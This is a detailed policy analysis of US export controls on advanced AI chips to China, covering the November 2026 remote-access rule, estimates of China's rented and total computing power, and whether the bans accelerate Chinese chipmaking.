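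ChinaTalk's April estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents was probably a little high. Its estimate of all rented capacity rose by less than 200,000 between April and November, but the Johor and Batam sites alone added 700,000 in ten months. If those sites grew steadily, they added about 400,000 after April. That would put the April total closer to 800,000 than to 1 million, which is well within ChinaTalk's range.

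The share fell from over a third to a fifth mainly because ChinaTalk now thinks China has far more computing power from other sources. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, compared with 2.8 million in the April estimate.

### Whether rented chips can train large models

In November, ChinaTalk also estimated that rented chips make up about a third of China's computing power in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models, because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It called the estimate illustrative.

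The delay in sending data between China and Southeast Asia seems a weak reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, as ChinaTalk did in April. During training, the chips exchange data many times a second, but they do this inside the data centre. The developer in China only has to send in the training data and code at the start and copy out the finished model at the end. A reader who commented on the April article thought China's limits on sending its citizens' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

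Chinese developers' use of the chips also suggests that they are suitable. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance moved training to foreign-owned data centres with top Nvidia chips, which a data-centre executive in Singapore called "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, who combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

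### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

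The limit equals about 750 H100s, but far fewer of the newer chips that Chinese companies now prefer to rent. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them, or 28 eight-chip servers, reach the limit. Few serious AI developers could work below it. Companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads. Two linked halls with 500 H100s each therefore count as 1,000.

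The ownership test follows the one for purchases, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. The rule also applies when an intermediary rents the chips and passes the capacity on, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers renting chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Without that provision, a Malaysian company could rent the chips, train a model for a Chinese client and send the client the model.

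Suppliers cannot escape the rule by not finding out who the tenants are, because its definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre operator will not disclose its customers, the supplier has to presume that the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. For example, a data centre in Johor that has served a Japanese bank has to ask BIS before renting the same chips to Tencent. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS will judge applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will consider. It expects only about 100 extra applications a year.

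The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. Companies must report using the exception, and it does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). ByteDance makes much of its money from recommending videos, so it could keep a good deal of its Johor capacity if BIS interprets the exception broadly. An inspector would also find it hard to tell from outside whether a cluster was ranking videos or training a chatbot.

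Separately, sellers need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to divert chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Oracle can therefore bring chips to Batam without a licence for the destination, but would need one to rent a large number of them to ByteDance. Holland & Knight says the rule also has a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

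BIS has threatened to act against countries that tolerate evasion, and may consider measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

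### Data centres in the United States

ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. This is probably because the rule controls exports and later transfers of chips abroad, and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 2027.

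If BIS keeps its current rules, Chinese companies could replace some of their lost capacity by renting computing power in the United States, the world's largest data-centre market. But they would have to compete with American AI companies for chips, and the US government could monitor their use and cut off their access at any time.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, models a policy in which the Trump administration sends Chinese renters to the big American cloud companies. In this scenario, the US lead peaks in 2027, when the United States has seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms. By 2030 it has only three to five times as much, depending on how fast Chinese chipmakers expand. Renting in America would therefore help China catch up, even though the chips would stay in the United States.

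### How long the rule might delay China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If China reaches a level of computing power in June that it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones, because developers need large clusters to train advanced models.

The main result is a rule of thumb. For every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented capacity that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. How much the rule stops depends on three things: how much of the rented capacity it legally covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much capacity leaks to Chinese users anyway. If these simply multiply,

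share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

The table applies this formula to three invented cases, at 1.1 months for each 10 points:

| | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 8 to 9 months |
| Middling enforcement | 85% | 30% | 30% | 42% | 4 to 5 months |
| Lax enforcement | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | under 2 months |

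ChinaTalk says that uncertainty about these factors explains about half the spread in its results.

The rule of thumb also seems to assume that renting would have grown quickly. IFP expected China's total computing power to grow from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in about a year, doubling roughly every 13 months. At that rate, losing half of its computing power would set China back 13 months, and losing a third would set it back only seven or eight. By ChinaTalk's figure, the delay would be about 11 months if the rule stopped all renting, which fits a rented share closer to half than to the present third. Such a rise is plausible, because IFP expected rented capacity to nearly triple by the end of 2027 while the rest grew by about two-thirds. But if landlords had run short of power or chips, renting would have grown more slowly and the rule would cause less delay.

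Chinese developers have therefore not yet rented most of the computing power that the rule can deny them. In IFP's forecast, China was to gain 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and rented chips would have provided 1.8 million of them.

ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American AI models to be smaller than the gap in computing power, because Chinese developers can learn from published work, train on the outputs of American models or use stolen models. They would still need chips to run the models for customers.

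Rhodium Group estimates that if the US government strictly enforced its controls on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, the US would have twelve times as much computing power as China in 2027, instead of six times. Ending the rentals would account for only part of that increase. IFP forecasts that China will have 8.8 million H100-equivalents, 2.8 million of them rented. Losing all the rented ones would leave China with 6 million and raise a sixfold US lead to about ninefold.

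### Doubts about enforcement

Rhodium does not expect strict enforcement, and thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between tight controls and a trade deal. The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, but its agency BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on it and wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Rhodium also cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

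The recommender exception could weaken the controls the most. Chris McGuire, the former US official, warned that if BIS applied it broadly it could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". One customer, probably ByteDance, provides 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue, so a single lenient decision could exempt a large part of the capacity in Johor.

Intermediaries are the rule's other weak point. Megaspeed was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk, and its business shows how hard it can be to find out who ultimately uses a cluster. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but only if the supplier knows or has good reason to suspect that the customer is acting for a Chinese company.

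On the other hand, slow licensing would make the rule stricter in practice. BIS has taken longer and longer to process licence applications over the past few years. An existing provider that has not received an answer by 17 February will have to stop serving its Chinese customers or risk losing its supply of chips.

### First effects on leases and Nvidia's objections

In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled the largest lease known to have collapsed, a reported five-year deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, after American officials had expressed concern. If those chips were Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the deal would have provided around 250,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

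Chinese companies have mostly just issued warnings so far, because existing leases can continue until February. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both companies are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, which smaller developers such as Moonshot lack. China could ease the shortage by letting in some of the H200s in Hong Kong.

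Jensen Huang objects that tighter controls waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips. This objection is stronger for renting than for selling. The United States cannot take back a chip once it is in China, but the cancelled Tencent deal suggests that it can make a chip's owner end a lease. Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips also keep writing their programs for Nvidia's hardware. However, renting gives Chinese developers computing power they could not get at home, and they keep the models they train with it after the lease ends.

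## How much computing power does China have in all, and how much would it have had?

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, according to ChinaTalk, and will probably have access to between 4.5 and 5 million by the end of the year. Those figures include chips they rent abroad. How much more they would have had without the American rules depends mostly on how many Nvidia chips they would have bought.

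### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026. Most of the figures for chips inside China run to the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
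| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the domestic H100-equivalents. Alibaba's T-Head is second with 70,500. It had sold about 470,000 chips, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's chip unit together add about 96,000, and five smaller companies add about 37,000. "Domestic" here means designed in China, so this row includes Huawei chips whose logic dies came from TSMC.

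The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. This is too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90 per cent range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

### Counting the work instead of the chips

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated the same total from the other end, by asking how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. He and the author of the first count did not compare numbers until both had finished. His calculation has four steps:

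1. Running models for users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents working without a break. Business customers who build on Chinese models take about 50,000 of these. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take 45,000, the figure Corvino trusts least, and recommendation systems take 30,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
2. Chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, so he assumes they work 55 per cent of the time. That gives 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000.
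3. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised them by half because he thinks Chinese companies understate their use, and scaled up to about twenty developers. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 per cent of capacity, each supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 of them.
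4. The two groups come to about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, since others are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the last step assumes that 20 per cent of the chips are working and so multiplies by five. If the share is 30 per cent, the total is 1.9 million, and if it is 10 per cent, the total is 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20 per cent figure on conversations and other people's estimates.

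He also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs, but the 20 per cent is supposed to cover those too. At a given moment, about 237,000 chips are serving users and, averaged over the year, 34,000 are training models. Dividing the sum of those two figures by 0.2 gives only about 1.4 million.

The evidence on demand therefore suggests that China has between one million and several million H100-equivalents. It rules out 100,000 or 20 million, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2 million from 4 million.

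### Newer totals

Two press reports give incompatible figures for a forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP). ServerNews gives 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives 1.7 million by the end of 2026 and another 1.3 million in 2027. The reports nearly agree on the share that comes from abroad (22 and 23 per cent), so they may describe the same forecast in different units.

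The lower figure can't be a full count in H100s. It would mean Chinese companies rent about 390,000 H100-equivalents, but the sites in Johor and Batam that ChinaTalk tracks added 700,000 between January and October alone. If the unit were Nvidia's B300, which is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, 1.7 million would be about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's November model implies a larger total of about 6 million H100-equivalents. The 1.2 million that it counts as rented are a third of the chips in clusters that can train the most advanced models, so those clusters contain about 3.6 million.

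The latest official Chinese figure is 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. Converting the figure into H100s requires knowing how many bits each number in those operations has, and officials do not always use the same length. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes an official 2025 target of 300 exaflops in 32-bit numbers.

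The 2026 figure of 2,592 exaflops most likely counts 16-bit operations. An H100 does 990 trillion of these a second, so the total would equal 2.6 million H100s. It would equal 1.3 million if the figure counts 8-bit operations, and more than 30 million if it counts 32-bit operations, which is far above any other estimate. An earlier official figure fits 16 bits better than 8. A reader of ChinaTalk's April article pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. At 16 bits, that would be 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. At 8 bits, it would be 800,000, less than ChinaTalk's figure for domestic chips alone.

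The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops of intelligent computing power in China for the whole of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China passed that in September.

### Why the totals differ

The estimates differ mostly because they are for different dates. China's supply is growing so fast that an estimate for the end of 2026 should be twice one for the end of 2025. The table below is a rough sum for 2026, with yearly additions taken from the estimates for each source.

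| Source | Added in 2026, H100-equivalents | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 1.1 million | Epoch AI's model, with Huawei at 80 per cent of output |
| Rented abroad | 840,000 | Johor and Batam kept growing at the January–October rate |
| Smuggled chips | 480,000 | Same as Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| Legal imports | 90,000 | Nvidia's licensed sales from August to October |
| Total | 2.5 million | |

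At the end of 2025, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and perhaps 500,000 rented (the November figure of 1.2 million, less the 700,000 added since January). Adding 2.5 million for 2026 gives 4.8 million at the end of that year. This is close to IFP's figure of 4.6 million, though the two probably share some inputs.

It doesn't explain ChinaTalk's 6 million. The extra million or so might be smuggled chips, because Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 goes up to 1.6 million, over a million more than ChinaTalk assumed in April.

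The estimates also differ because some include rented chips and others don't. The official figure probably covers only computers in China, so the comparable figures are about 3.6 million from IFP and 4.8 million from ChinaTalk's November model. Officials might also miss some smuggled chips, since their owners have reasons not to report them.

Chips also run below their rated speed, but this has only a small effect on the total. If all domestic chips fell as far short of their rated speed as the 910C did when DeepSeek used it, the 904,000 would do the work of about 700,000, which would lower the April total by 7 per cent.

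### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk compared its figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million for all leading AI chips sold. Its figure is about 14 per cent of that total.

Other published estimates of China's share are lower because they leave out some of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's estimate of where chips have ended up since 2022, reported in October and based on customs records and Chinese production data, is about 10 per cent for China and 72 per cent for the United States.

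China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips up to June 2026, but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data. The average chip that went to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

China's share of the world's computing power is also shrinking, though its total grows every year. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's expected output for 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is more than the world's stock at the start of the year. Google's supplier Broadcom also shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, nearly as much as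 China gained from all sources in the whole year. Nvidia's output alone would bring the world's stock to 43 million by the end of 2026, and China's 4.8 million would be 11 per cent of that. With other companies' chips included, China's share must be under a tenth.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. According to ServerNews' account of IFP's work, that ratio applies only to computing power for training models. Epoch AI's figures for where chips ended up give a ratio of about seven to one for all uses.

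### What China would have bought

A starting point for guessing what China would have bought is its share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the rules, which was historically 20 to 25 per cent. American cloud companies have raised their spending enormously since then, so China might have slipped to 10 per cent even if nobody had restricted anything. The calculation below tries both 10 and 20 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, on these assumptions:

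- Nvidia would still have made 23 million H100-equivalents, and the Chinese government would have let its companies buy them.
- Nobody would have smuggled chips, so the ban caused all 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.
- The ban caused half of the growth in renting. ByteDance would have needed some foreign data centres for TikTok anyway.
- The ban caused a quarter of domestic output. Huawei is short of memory, not customers, but four years of guaranteed orders have probably paid for some extra capacity.

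The last two are guesses. In millions of H100-equivalents, the result for 2026 is:

| | China buys 10% | China buys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the rules | 2.30 | 4.60 |
| Actual legal imports | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lost imports | 2.21 | 4.51 |
| Made up by smuggling | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Made up by renting | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Made up by domestic output | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Net loss | 1.03 | 3.33 |
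| Offset | 0.53 | 0.26 |

China gained about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Without the rules it would have gained about 3.5 million in the 10 per cent case and 5.8 million in the 20 per cent case. The rules therefore cut its new supply by 29 per cent in the first case and 57 per cent in the second.

These figures cover one year. China also lost purchases in 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia was making far fewer chips then, so most of the loss by volume is recent.

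### Halving and doubling the assumptions

The next table shows the change in China's supply in 2026 if the other sources made up half as much as assumed, or twice as much. It also includes a case in which China would have bought only 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

| China's purchases without the rules | Other sources make up 0.59 million | 1.18 million | 2.36 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Nvidia's output | −0.47 | +0.12 | +1.30 |
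| 10% | −1.62 | −1.03 | +0.15 |
| 20% | −3.92 | −3.33 | −2.15 |

If China would have bought 20 per cent of Nvidia's output, it lost more than 2 million H100-equivalents, whatever one assumes about the other sources. If it would have bought 10 per cent, it lost about a million, and the loss disappears only under the assumptions in the right-hand column, which are close to impossible on present estimates. Smuggling, renting and domestic production together added only 2.42 million in 2026, so nearly all of those chips would have to result from the ban to make up 2.36 million. But Huawei was already making AI chips in 2019, three years before the rules.

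More smuggling than anyone has estimated could also close the gap. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling in 2025 is 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If smugglers moved that many in 2026 and the other assumptions held, China would still be about 200,000 short in the 10 per cent case.

If China would have received 5 per cent of Nvidia's output without the ban, the ban did not reduce its supply of computing power. The ban reduced supply only if China would have received more than about 5.5 per cent, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

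The net loss also depends on the estimate of chip output. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an earlier IFP estimate that all American companies together would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. That is about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, a third less than Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone. With that total, the net loss falls to about 300,000 H100-equivalents in the 10 per cent case and 1.9 million in the 20 per cent case.

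### Would Chinese companies have had the money?

Chinese budgets may be too small for the 20 per cent case. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that capital, as well as computing power, constrains Chinese AI companies.

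A B300 costs about $40,000, or $17,600 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a tenth of Nvidia's output would cost China $40 billion, which the four companies could afford. A fifth would cost $81 billion, which is four-fifths of their budget and would leave little for buildings, power and networks. If companies bought chips in proportion to their total spending, China would get about 12 per cent of them ($102 billion of $866 billion), so a 10 per cent share is more realistic than 20 per cent.

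But Chinese budgets are low partly because so few chips are available to buy. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. At the planned price of $27,000 for an H200, those would have cost about $92 billion, though some of the applications were surely inflated. The $102 billion also excludes state bodies, telephone companies and smaller AI developers, which buy chips too.

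The ban also reduces how much computing power China gets from a fixed budget, provided that China would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. At September 2026 prices, Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year would cost about $28 billion and supply 880,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would buy about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia.

That last condition is doubtful for 2026, when Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved. The January 2026 rule gives a smaller estimate of what China could have bought. CNAS (2026) calculated that the rule's volume condition would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or up to 2.3 million if the administration allowed every chip that the rule newly permitted. The higher figure matches the 10 per cent case. China took about 90,000, so US and Chinese restrictions both contributed to a large part of the loss for 2026, and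 the arithmetic can't separate their effects.

### Would Nvidia have had the chips?

Nvidia was selling everything it could make. In October 2025 it reported $500 billion in orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips for 2025 and 2026. By March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected at least $1 trillion in orders through 2027 and said "we are going to be short", according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese buyers would have competed for the same chips.

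With chips in short supply, extra buyers with $40 billion to spend would have raised prices for everyone, and Chinese companies, with an eighth of the Americans' budget, would have been among the first to drop out. China's share would therefore probably have been lower than its spending alone suggests, perhaps 8 or 9 per cent instead of 12. On the central assumptions, China would still have lost between 600,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents to the bans.

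## Do the bans make China's own chip industry grow faster?

The bans probably do make China's chip industry grow faster, but by much less than the rise in Chinese companies' market share suggests. The calculation for 2026 above used a guess that the bans caused a quarter of China's output of AI chips. Critics of the bans would put the figure much higher. They argue that by shutting Nvidia out of China, the US government gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers the customers and money they need to replace Nvidia.

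### Market share is not output

As the earlier invented example showed, domestic companies can gain market share without making more chips. A similar calculation can be made with real figures. The research company IDC counted about 4 million AI cards (circuit boards that carry AI chips) shipped in China in 2025. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of them, or 41 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

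The table starts from IDC's count. In the middle column, foreign sales stop and Chinese companies ship as many cards as before. In the last column, Chinese shipments grow by 83 per cent and foreign companies keep a tenth of the market. Both figures come from TrendForce's August forecast for high-end chips, as reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market*. IDC's count is broader than TrendForce's, so the last column is only an illustration.

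| Thousands of cards | 2025 | Imports stop, Chinese output unchanged | Chinese output up 83%, foreign share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,650 | 1,650 | 3,020 |
| Foreign | 2,360 | 0 | 335 |
| Total | 4,010 | 1,650 | 3,355 |
| Chinese share | 41% | 100% | 90% |
| Change in total | | −59% | −16% |

In the middle column, Chinese companies take the whole market without increasing their output. In the last column, they nearly double their output, but buyers still get fewer cards than the year before.

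Cards also differ in speed, so the 41 per cent is hard to interpret, and a fall in the number of cards need not mean a fall in computing power. If Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were on average as fast as the H20, they had the combined arithmetic speed of 330,000 H100s. Huawei's 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, most of them from 2025, had that of about 480,000. Chinese companies may therefore already have led the market in arithmetic speed in 2025, but Nvidia's cards would still have had several times the memory speed of Huawei's.

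What IDC counted as an Nvidia card is also unclear. Nvidia sold roughly 330,000 H20s in the quarter before the April 2025 ban and almost none afterwards, so most of the 2.2 million must be cheaper models, such as professional graphics cards, or chips that reached China by unofficial routes.

### The published shares

The most quoted figures come from the research firm Bernstein, and press reports disagree about them. According to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), Bernstein in December 2025 put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2025. It forecast that in 2026 Nvidia would have 8 per cent, Huawei about 50 per cent and AMD about 12 per cent.

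Other reports give the same 8 per cent forecast for Nvidia's share but start from a lower figure. Park's *The Great Decoupling* puts the share at 39 per cent in 2024, while MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* puts it at roughly 40 per cent in 2025, about level with Huawei. The 2025 date is more likely, because Bernstein had put Nvidia's 2024 share far higher, and Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, a trade-press report from January 2026, also describes the two companies as level. Bernstein therefore seems to have lowered its 2025 estimate from 54 to about 40 per cent within weeks.

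TrendForce changed its forecast even more. In December 2025, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) forecast that Chinese chips would take 50 per cent of the home market in 2026. By August 2026, TrendForce expected them to take nearly 90 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. If both figures describe roughly the same market, the increase could come entirely from Chinese companies selling nine times as many chips as TrendForce had expected, or entirely from foreign companies selling one-ninth as many. The second is far closer to what happened, because few of the H200s that TrendForce had expected Chinese companies to buy ever arrived.

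Shipment forecasts are a better guide to growth than market shares. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end data-centre chips in 2026, up 136 per cent from about 900,000 in 2025. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output rises by 88 per cent. So Chinese chipmaking is roughly doubling in a year, though this is much slower than the market shares imply.

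Buyers were planning a slower shift. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, executives whom Bloomberg surveyed expected to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products over the following twelve months, up from 30 per cent. They still hoped to spend more than half on foreign chips.

### How a ban could speed up Chinese chipmaking

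A ban helps Chinese chipmakers most directly by giving them customers. In 2025 local governments in many provinces built "intelligent computing centres", often with an implicit instruction to buy Chinese chips, according to IDC's data. That is a Chinese policy, but American bans make it easier to carry out, because a company loses much less by giving up the weaker H20 than by giving up an H100.

New customers also improve the software. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the controls had pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon on making their models and chips fit together. Huawei has made its 950PR more compatible with CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most developers use, to make switching easier. This effect could outlast a ban, because a company that has moved its programs to Huawei's chips and fixed the faults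 has less reason to go back to Nvidia.

Chinese chipmakers also plan to produce more. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Chan, more than four times IDC's count for 2025. SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and a group of factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and NAURA receive government support, and SMIC is testing the first Chinese lithography machine of the type it now buys from ASML. These are mostly targets, and the chip designers compete for the same few production lines, so if SMIC makes more dies for Cambricon, it may make fewer for Huawei.

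Profit forecasts from Chinese chip companies are weak evidence that the bans make the industry grow faster. Several companies forecast higher profits for 2025, and an expert quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* (2026) partly credited the space that American restrictions had left in the market. But Global Times is a state newspaper, and none of the companies the article names designs a rival to Nvidia's chips. They make goods such as memory products, circuit boards and screens, or package and test chips for others. Some would have profited from the worldwide AI boom without any ban.

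Stock-market listings are a little more informative. Morgan Stanley estimated that about 60 per cent of companies listing in 2026 contribute to China's drive for self-sufficient supply chains, up from 41 per cent in 2022, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. Investors clearly want to fund these companies, but the share was already large in 2022, when the chip ban had barely begun.

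The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but have made its push for chip independence more unified and urgent. Chan agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now and may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term.

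### A policy older than the bans

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the US AI chip rules of October 2022. Of the two largest Chinese foundries, Hua Hong dates from the 1990s and SMIC from 2000. In 2014 the government set out to make China a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030, and created a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan.

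Much of what looks like a reaction to the bans might have happened anyway, but China's plans seem to have become more urgent each time the United States acted. Chan names two turning points: the measures of the first Trump administration, which cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the Chinese government added a third round to the fund, of 344 billion yuan, more than the first two combined. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past the American controls.

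China's AI chip market is the best evidence that state policy alone was not enough. Eight years after the 2014 plan, Nvidia still had about 95 per cent of that market by its own claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Chinese companies could buy the best chips in the world and mostly did. But AI chips were then a small business, and the Chinese government had little reason to favour them over memory or phone chips. After ChatGPT's release, the government would probably have pushed harder for Chinese AI chips even if the A100 had stayed on sale.

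This history and Beijing's refusal of H20s and H200s in 2025 and 2026 fit IFP's argument that Beijing would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington sold. But the refusal may have been a response to the earlier American bans.

### A shortage of parts, not of orders

Extra orders raise output only if factories can fill them, and Huawei is already short of memory. Chan names the production of advanced logic dies, rather than memory, as the main bottleneck. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging as severely constrained and says the gap between demand and supply is still widening, and neither source names a lack of customers as a constraint.

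Huawei can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia competes, so this year the ban helps it mainly by letting it charge more. Huawei can spend the extra money on research and new factories, which can raise output later, but only as far as Chinese companies can get the machines and memory they need.

Chinese companies placed large orders for Nvidia's workstation cards in 2026. These orders also suggest that some of the customers Huawei gained because of the ban would leave Huawei if sales reopened fully, unless the Chinese government stopped them.

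### What happened while Nvidia could sell the H20

Competition from Nvidia did not stop Huawei from preparing to expand. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China between the October 2023 rule and April 2025, when Washington banned the chip. Huawei obtained logic dies from TSMC through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and in the last months of 2024 Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, stockpiled Korean memory. Before the ban, Huawei therefore already had much of what went into the 800,000 chips it sold in 2025, so the ban cannot have caused that part of its growth.

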